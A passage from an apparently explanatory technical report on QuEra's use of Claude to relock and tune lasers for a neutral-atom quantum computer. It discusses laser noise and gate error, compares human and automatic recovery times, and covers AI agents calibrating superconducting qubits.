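Hardware can also remove noise that is too fast for feedback to correct. Li and colleagues compare the laser's light with light that has passed through the reference cavity, which filters out the servo bumps, and use the difference to correct the beam further along its path. Because this correction does not go back into the laser, it cannot make the loop oscillate. Physicists at the University of Hamburg built such a scheme for a quantum-computing experiment with ytterbium atoms. Unlike changing the feedback settings, this method requires extra optics for each laser.

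### How a 21 kHz figure fits a 1 kHz tolerance

QuEra gives an illustrative tolerance of ±1 kHz or better for its lasers, but the tuned laser has a spread of 21 kHz. Both numbers can be right if they apply to different time scales.

If a laser's frequency swings 30 kHz to either side of its target 220,000 times a second, it can be as much as 30 kHz off at any instant. But each swing is followed 2.3 microseconds later by one in the opposite direction, so the average over a millisecond is within about 43 Hz of the target. The swings are also too brief to spread the light much, so about 99% of it stays at the central frequency and the rest appears 220 kHz to either side.

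In the Hamburg laser, for example, the lock narrowed the central peak to about 3 kHz, but the servo bumps remained about 500 kHz from it. Measuring only the central peak would make this laser look very quiet, while including the bumps would give a much larger number.

The ±1 kHz figure is probably the range the laser's centre frequency has to stay within, and the 21 kHz figure is probably how far the frequency strays over short times. Nobody can tell whether the tuned laser meets QuEra's requirement unless the first figure is given a time span and the second an exact definition.

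### What laser noise does to a gate

Fast noise matters if the atoms respond to it, which depends on the length of the gate. Fluctuations much slower than the gate act like a fixed offset from the right frequency. Fluctuations at about the rate at which the laser drives the qubit do the most harm because they stay in step with the qubit's motion, so the errors they cause add up. The effects of much faster fluctuations mostly cancel before the gate ends.

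*Tailoring Record Breaking Laser Stability Coordinating Precise Atomic Dances* (2025), from the Colorado physics institute JILA, describes frequency noise as one of the main limitations of lasers in many experiments. JILA's physicists built a laser with its noise spectrum shaped to suit the operations they wanted to perform on atoms, and reached a record low error rate for their type of qubit.

Long-term stability alone would not have been enough. *A High-Power Clock Laser Spectrally Tailored for High-Fidelity Quantum State Engineering* explains that physicists can transfer the stability of an excellent cavity to another wavelength with a frequency comb, a laser whose light consists of many evenly spaced frequencies. But each of those frequencies carries little power, so the random arrival of its photons limits how far the fast noise can be reduced. A laser stabilised in this way can therefore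 be very stable over a second but still too noisy over a microsecond.

The peak at 220 kHz matters to QuEra if noise at that frequency can disturb a gate. The Hamburg group expects to drive its atoms to Rydberg states at around a million cycles per second. A pulse that moves an atom from one level to the other would then last half a microsecond. In that time a 220 kHz fluctuation completes only a ninth of a cycle, so it would affect the atom almost as a fixed offset.

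The formula from the start of this reference gives a rough estimate of the error per pulse. With Ω at 1 MHz, an offset of 58 kHz causes an error of at least 0.34%, and an offset of 21 kHz causes about 0.04%. These estimates treat the linewidth as a typical offset, which it may not be, and assume that QuEra uses this laser for gates of that speed. The peak could have caused more error in a slower gate, with Ω close to 220 kHz.

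QuEra has not published the gate fidelity (how closely a gate produces the intended state) for either the specialist's settings or Claude's. The benefit to a computation could be small if most errors come from something else, such as the motion of the atoms or fluctuations in the laser's brightness. If those added 1% error per pulse, removing the peak would lower the total error per pulse in this example from about 1.34% to 1.04%. Running the same gates with both settings would measure the difference directly.

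## How the speed compares with human engineers and other automatic systems

The recovery program relocks the laser much faster than a person can, but Claude takes much longer than a specialist to tune it. QuEra reports how long people take to do both jobs and to set up the laser at a new wavelength. The 16-hour figure for Claude's tuning comes from noze's summary of the case study.

| Task | By hand | Automatic | Faster by the clock |
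|---|---|---|---|
| Relocking, wavelength unchanged | 5 to 10 minutes | 0.9 to 5.4 seconds (program) | Program, 56 to 670 times |
| Relocking after a large hop | 5 to 10 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds (program) | Program, 21 to 60 times |
| Tuning | 15 to 30 minutes | 16 hours (Claude) | Specialist, 32 to 64 times |
| Setting up a new wavelength | Weeks | One night (Claude) | Claude, by an uncertain factor |

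The highest ratio, 670, compares the program's fastest recovery with an expert's slowest. It is probably too high, because QuEra gives a single range of expert times for all faults, and a blocked beam should be easier to fix than a large hop. If an expert needed only one minute to fix a blocked beam, a program that took 5.4 seconds would be 11 times faster, not 56. QuEra had also automated recovery from common disturbances years earlier, so its experts mostly dealt with the severe ones. Ratios from 21 to 60 are therefore the best supported.

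### Elapsed time and attended time

These ratios compare how long the laser is out of use (elapsed time), not how long a person has to work on it (attended time). The two are about the same when an expert relocks the laser by hand, but when the program does it, attended time is zero unless the program fails.

An expert taking 5 to 10 minutes per fault would have spent about 3.6 to 7.2 hours correcting the 43 spontaneous mode hops during the pilot. The finished program, at 14 seconds each, would have needed about 10 minutes in total. If the pilot lasted six weeks, even 7.2 hours would be less than 1% of that time. The greater benefit is that nobody had to be available on 43 unpredictable occasions, some of them probably at night.

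When Claude tunes the laser, it saves the specialist's attention but not time. It ran 363 experiments in 16 hours, or one every 2.6 minutes, and a specialist could finish a tuning session in the time Claude needed for 6 to 11 of them. Claude had to find out by measuring which settings to change, whereas a specialist starts with a good idea. The extra hours made the laser quieter than it was with the specialist's settings.

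Long tuning runs matter little on a testbed, but a computer cannot use a laser for calculations while Claude tries settings on it. For a machine with 99% uptime, one 16-hour run would take up 18% of a year's downtime. Tuning five lasers once a year, one after another, would take 80 hours, compared with 2.5 hours at most for a specialist. QuEra plans to package the tuning as a standalone tool, which could be faster if it starts from what Claude has already learned about the settings.

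For a new wavelength, a 12-hour night would be about 7 times faster than two weeks of manual work if one counts only the 80 working hours, or 28 times faster if one counts all 336 hours in those weeks.

The two times may also cover different amounts of work. QuEra writes that Claude left the second lock about ten times quieter "than it was found", so a lock already existed at that wavelength. Engineers had presumably already aligned the mirrors and detectors, which Claude could not have done through software. If the weeks this work usually takes include that alignment, Claude did only part of the same work overnight.

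### How reliable the human times are

QuEra timed 700 runs of the program but has published no timed trials of engineers on the same faults. The range of 5 to 10 minutes for experts looks like an estimate from experience. QuEra does not say how many experts the range is based on or whether it includes failed attempts.

To compare a specialist with Claude directly, engineers could induce five faults from each of the seven classes and ask the specialist to repair them without knowing the cause. At 10 minutes each, the 35 repairs would take less than six hours. The test would also show how often the specialist's first attempt fails, which matters as much to the comparison as the time.

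The human times look too short because they omit some delays. QuEra describes the 5 to 10 minutes as "attended recovery", which excludes the drive to the laboratory. With a 30-minute drive, a repair at night would take 35 to 40 minutes, and the program would be 150 to 240 times faster even after a large hop. Someone also has to notice the fault before setting off. The published range is more realistic during the day, with an expert in the next room.

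The program's times also leave out the weeks that people spent on the pilot. QuEra has not published their hours, but the hand-written script gives a rough idea of the scale. It took four specialists two to three weeks, or 320 to 480 hours. If the pilot took as much staff time and each recovery saved 5 to 10 minutes, the program would have to handle about 1,900 to 5,800 lock losses to make up for that time. If each recovery also saved an hour of driving, 270 to 440 would be enough.

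A single laser could take many years to reach even the lower of these numbers. Fifty lasers, each with one severe fault a month, would have 600 faults a year, so the program could repay its cost within a year if every fault required a drive. This estimate assumes that engineers can adapt the program to other lasers with little extra work, which QuEra has not yet shown. It also counts only staff time, but saving a long computation from a laser fault could be worth far more than an hour of an expert's time.

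### Relocking without an AI model

Engineers can build fast relocking systems without AI, and some are faster than QuEra's. Red Pitaya's *Autonomous Sub-100ms Laser Relocking in Trapped-Ion Quantum Experiments* (2026) describes one from ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, that recovers a lock in under 100 milliseconds. That is at least nine times faster than the quickest recovery by QuEra's program.

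The ETH system measures the brightness of the light passing through an optical cavity. When the brightness falls below a set level, the controller freezes its accumulated error so the piezo does not run to the end of its range. It then sweeps the piezo over a small range around its last position and doubles the range after each sweep until the light returns. Finally, it moves the piezo smoothly to the right position and restarts the feedback.

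Doubling the width of each sweep lets the search find small disturbances quickly and still reach large ones. Suppose each sweep takes 10 milliseconds and the first covers 1% of the piezo's range. A small shift then takes one or two sweeps to find, and the search covers the whole range by the end of the eighth sweep, after 80 milliseconds.

The group tested the system by knocking the table and blocking the beam. The system restored the lock of a cavity, not the frequency of a laser. The cavity was a ring of mirrors that doubles the frequency of laser light to produce ultraviolet, and the piezo moved one of the mirrors to keep the ring resonant with the incoming light. Because the laser sets the frequency, neighbouring resonances of such a ring can work equally well. QuEra's program, by contrast, has to find one particular resonance and, after a large hop, also turn a mechanical filter.

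The ETH result is therefore comparable only with QuEra's easier faults, and the hardware differs even for those. Red Pitaya sells the circuit board the system runs on, and its article gives neither a success rate nor a number of trials. The ETH group does not appear to have published its own paper on the relocker.

The widening search dates back to at least 2018, when *Compact embedded device for lock-in measurements and experiment active control* used it. The device's developers hit the optical table hard and recorded three cycles of relocking while the table was still vibrating. A very fast relocker can therefore restore a lock before the disturbance is over and then lose it again.

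Recovery times vary widely even among simple lasers. The laser in *A Field-Deployable 2U Ultra-Stable Laser with Sub-Hertz Linewidth* relocked within 1.5 seconds in about 98% of trials. The one in *An auto-locking ultra-stable laser with sub-hertz linewidth* took a median of 16.6 seconds, longer than QuEra's program takes for its hardest faults. Neither system uses an AI model, so the difference must come from the hardware and the search method.

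*Mid-circuit measurements on a single species neutral alkali atom quantum processor* (2023) describes a titanium-sapphire laser that relocks automatically in a neutral-atom quantum computer, which is the closest match to QuEra's problem. The laser produces infrared light at 918 nm, and a second cavity converts it to blue light at 459 nm for operations on single qubits.

That system uses three instruments to check the lock. A power meter measures how much light passes through the reference cavity, and a wavemeter shows whether the laser has moved to another of the cavity's resonances. A small camera photographs the shape of the transmitted beam, because a cavity can also sustain light in patterns with several bright spots, and these patterns have slightly different frequencies. A laser locked to one of them is at the wrong frequency, even if the wavemeter is too imprecise to detect the error.

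While the laser is locked, the system keeps calibrating the wavemeter against the cavity, which reduces the effect of the wavemeter's slow drift. If the laser unlocks and drifts too far, the system moves the laser's frequency back towards the correct resonance. About 70% of attempts to relock the laser succeed. Some of the system's control settings eventually reach their limits, and it then has to start again.

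### What Claude added besides speed

The 2023 system already used software to combine a cavity signal with a wavelength check on the same type of laser, so neither part of the approach was new. Claude's program succeeded far more often, in 99.3% of its trials. The two success rates come from different lasers and different faults, so the difference between them does not measure Claude's contribution exactly. But QuEra's own hand-written script also had a success rate of only 58% on the testbed. The hard part seems to have been recovering reliably from severe faults, which Claude's program did.

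Reliability matters more for staffing than speed does. A program that took a full minute but was just as reliable would save nearly as much expert time as QuEra's, while a faster one that fixed only 70% of faults would still need an expert for the rest.

QuEra also values the narrow spread of the recovery times. If a large hop always takes 10 to 14 seconds to repair, the computer's operators can plan for that pause, which they can't do in the same way when the repair depends on an expert who may be asleep or on another job.

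The evidence that Claude saved engineering time is weaker, because the pilot involved a task force from several parts of the company whose staff hours are unknown. Any saving should be easier to see on the next laser or subsystem, where engineers can reuse some of the pilot's work. The second wavelength is an early sign of this, but it involved tuning rather than a new recovery program.

### AI agents that calibrate other quantum computers

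Two studies from 2026 compare AI agents with people working on superconducting qubits, which are tiny circuits cooled to near absolute zero. Before using a chip, researchers have to calibrate it by measuring each qubit's frequency and finding the microwave pulses that control it. Each measurement supplies settings for the next.

*Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at MIT with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a six-qubit chip that nobody had measured before. The agent made 40 measurements on the four fixed-frequency qubits, and researchers stepped in to improve only four of those measurements.

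The agent had more trouble with a qubit whose frequency changes with a magnetic field. The signal was faint, and the agent gave up on getting a good fit until a researcher suggested a wider scan. It later accepted a scan that had missed part of the signal, until the researcher pointed this out. An experienced person needs about a day for a set of fixed-frequency qubits and about a week for tunable ones.

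The agent did not shorten those times. Yankelevich and colleagues report, from experience rather than timed trials, that agents take longer than experienced researchers even when the agents find the right settings. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) also says that experts may still find the best settings faster. Agents are useful because they can take measurements overnight or while researchers do other work, as Claude did when it tuned QuEra's laser. However, the researchers first had to spend several months working out what information the agent needed.

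In *Vibe Calibration*, a Chinese team (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that is also faster than a human expert in elapsed time. The team used Anthropic's Claude Code software, but with a version of the Chinese model Qwen that they had trained for the task. The agent calibrated 108 of a chip's 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. The team estimates that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the whole chip.

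The team also timed one human expert, which QuEra did not do. The expert and the agent calibrated the same 16 qubits with the same sequence of measurements. The expert took 3.8 hours and the agent took 0.6, so the agent was 6.3 times faster. Their results agreed on 14 of the 16 qubits. At the expert's pace, all 112 qubits would have taken about 27 hours, so the estimate of 18 to 24 hours does not exaggerate the agent's advantage.

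The full-chip comparison has other weaknesses. The expert adjusted each qubit to the point where magnetic noise disturbs it least, while the agent only came close to that point. As a result, the qubits kept a superposition for a median of 14.4 microseconds in the expert's measurements and 7.9 in the agent's. The agent may have been faster partly because it skipped this fine adjustment. The team also describes the agent's run as free of human intervention, although its 4.7 hours include time for reconnecting cables by hand. The 16-qubit test is fairer, because the expert's and the agent's superposition times showed no statistically significant difference.

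The Chinese agent had two advantages over the one at MIT. It followed decision trees that the team had prepared with experts on smaller chips, and it measured groups of qubits at the same time. At MIT, the measurements ran one after another. In one overnight run, a program supervised by the agent took 200 measurements in 12 hours, or one every 3.6 minutes.

Claude's tuning experiments at QuEra took nearly as long, at 2.6 minutes each. Yankelevich and colleagues say the measurements are the main limit on speed, so adding more agents would not help. If the same is true of QuEra's laser, a model that reasons faster would shorten the 16 hours only slightly. To save more time, Claude would have to find good settings in fewer experiments, or QuEra would have to shorten each one.
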